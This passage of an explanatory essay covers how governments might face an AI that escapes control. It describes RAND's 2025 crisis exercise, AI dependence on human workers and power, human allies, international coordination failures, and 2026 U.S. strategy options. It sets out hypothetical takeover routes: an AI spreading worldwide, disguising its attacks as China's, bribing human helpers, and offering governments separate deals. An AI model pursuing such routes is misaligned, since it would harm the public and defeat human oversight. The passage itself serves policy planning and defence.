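Vermeer thinks such programs are the most likely of the three options to work but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that people would probably have no reliable way to defeat an AI that had spread worldwide, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on preventing this. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. These would harm far fewer people, so it would be much better to act while the AI was still in a few known places.

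### An exercise with American officials

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report how people reacted to this kind of crisis in a game. RAND ran the game four times in 2025, with a different group of 11 to 14 people each time. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the others were policy analysts. The participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

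Each game lasted two hours and had two stages. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had since spread around the world and were taking over factories.

The participants struggled most with not knowing who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan if the attacker was China, but wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks if it was an AI, and they could hardly do both. They identified some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspicious data centres and strengthening the defences of power and water systems.

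They also found that the government was poorly equipped to act. It had no good way to shut down particular robots or vehicles, and would need help from the companies that made them, some of which were foreign. Participants wanted backup systems for essential services, a way to communicate that the AI had not compromised, and a private channel to China set up in advance. Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither could agree on what civilians should do. Some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

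The AI's success was scripted, so we can't infer from the exercise whether an AI could do any of this. We also can't infer how real officials would behave with lives at stake. But the exercise does show how confusion about who is attacking could help an AI, regardless of its intelligence. The government in the game spent a week unsure who its enemy was, which gave the AI time to spread. An AI that understood this could make its attacks look like China's.

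### What an AI needs from people

Vermeer's scenario assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers. No AI could do so in 2026. AI chips come from a few extremely complicated factories, and data centres need electricity, cooling and repairs. People run nearly all of this, and they could refuse to continue.

How much this would help depends on how soon the AI would feel the loss. Without electricity, a data centre can run on its own generators until the fuel runs out, which usually takes a few days at most. A chip shortage would take far longer to matter. If 10 percent of an AI's chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have

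0.9^5 ≈ 59 percent

of them after five years. So people who control the power stations have a much stronger hold over an AI than people who control only the chip factories. Neither group needs the AI to have a flaw.

An AI's dependence on human workers would protect people better against extermination than against domination. An AI that killed the engineers at its power stations would soon stop working. But it could rule them, just as conquerors have ruled the people who supplied their food and labour. Refusing to keep the AI running would also do serious harm once hospitals and food deliveries relied on the same data centres.

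An AI's dependence on people gives even less protection against a foreign state with a superintelligence, since that state has plenty of people willing to maintain the system. The state's rivals could refuse to sell it chips or chipmaking machines, which would slow its next generation of AI but leave the existing one running.

Robots could gradually remove the protection that comes from an AI's need for human workers. According to an April 2025 RAND report quoted by The Sociable, a technology news site, robots might be "one software update or hack away" from a robot insurgency, in which someone with an advanced AI uses them to do physical harm. Hijacked robots could let an AI act physically, but it would still depend on people, because robots break down and the parts to repair them come from many factories that need human workers.

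An AI would no longer need human labour once robots could mine, manufacture and repair everything they needed, including more robots and chips. If 100,000 such robots could double their number every year, there would be about 100 million after ten years. Nobody knows when automated industry might reach this point, but companies have a strong incentive to move towards it because each step saves wages, and each step also leaves fewer people who could refuse to help the AI.

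Some participants in the RAND exercise suggested building robots and vehicles with physical off switches that hacked software could not override. These switches would preserve some human control as automation spreads. But a switch that lets the government stop every delivery van would also be useful to an enemy, and participants raised concerns about security and civil rights.

### Human allies and divided governments

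These methods all require many people to work together. An AI would not have to defeat all of them if it could persuade some to join it, as Cortés did in Mexico. The four requirements in RAND's extinction study include human help, which an AI might get by offering money, medical treatment or victory over a hated rival. Many of its helpers might never learn whom they were working for. Others might help openly because they thought the AI would govern better than their own politicians.

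The number of allies an AI would need depends on its plan. Keeping a power station running against the government's wishes would require the staff and perhaps some armed guards, while starting an epidemic might require only a few people in a laboratory. So even if nearly everyone refused to cooperate, the AI might still find enough helpers for the most destructive plans.

Governments might also fail to act together. If every country agreed to switch off its large data centres until the crisis was over, a country that secretly left its own running would gain an economic and military advantage over the others and give the AI somewhere to survive. Fear that another country would cheat could be enough to prevent such an agreement. States racing to build superintelligence face a similar trust dilemma, but here an AI could also offer each government a separate deal.

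The participants in RAND's exercise also worried that other states would attack while the United States was distracted by the crisis. A government that feared this would be reluctant to shut down the networks its armed forces used, even if the AI was using them too.

A government might also come into conflict with its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence capable of making a state dominant abroad would also give the people controlling it enormous power at home, probably more than elections and courts could check. Foreign nuclear weapons would not protect those citizens. They would have to rely on soldiers, officials and engineers to refuse unlawful orders, and those refusals would matter less if an AI could do their jobs.

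Superior intelligence would help an AI exploit these divisions, but they would exist without it. Finding a flaw in the AI would not remove them, since people would still have to agree on when to exploit the flaw and who would bear the resulting harm.

### Strategies in 2026

American strategists have mostly responded to these difficulties by planning for several possible futures. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, summarises a RAND paper that compares seven strategies for the United States.

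| Strategy | What the United States would do | When it would make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead in AI and suppress its rivals | A decisive advantage is possible and the United States could keep it |
| Co-development | Build a safe superintelligence together with other countries, including China | Countries can cooperate and verify what the others are doing |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally and prepare to recover from accidents | People and advanced AI can coexist |
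| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above a certain level of AI | Countries can agree to hold back and check that others do |
| Deterrence | Stop its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign projects | It is possible to suppress other countries' projects |
| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements | Everything else has failed |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and rapid development to make AI safe | Holding AI back is more dangerous than building it |

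RAND treats a decisive strategic advantage as one of five major uncertainties. Since nobody can resolve them yet, it recommends a strategy called Freedom of Action, which means spending money now to keep as many options open as possible, including on tools for monitoring AI projects at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, and emergency plans. Clark thinks current American policy is closest to acceleration and compares it to upgrading a car's engine without paying for brakes or seatbelts.

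Keeping every option open may not be possible, however. If the United States prepares to suppress its rivals, they will be less likely to trust it in a joint project. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers how either the United States or China might lose power as well as gain it as AGI is developed. A government that saw only the possible gains would underestimate what its rival might do to avoid losing power.

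Other RAND work puts less weight on winning. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, but propose neither a race nor a pause. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country also needs resilience to compete, because advanced AI will cause disruptions as it spreads through the economy.

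Resilience helps even if the AI has no exploitable flaw and nobody has identified the attacker. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is harder to cripple, whether the attacker is a foreign army, a criminal or a superintelligence. Manual operation would not defeat any of them, but it would make switching off compromised computers less dangerous, which would give a government more time to find out who was attacking.
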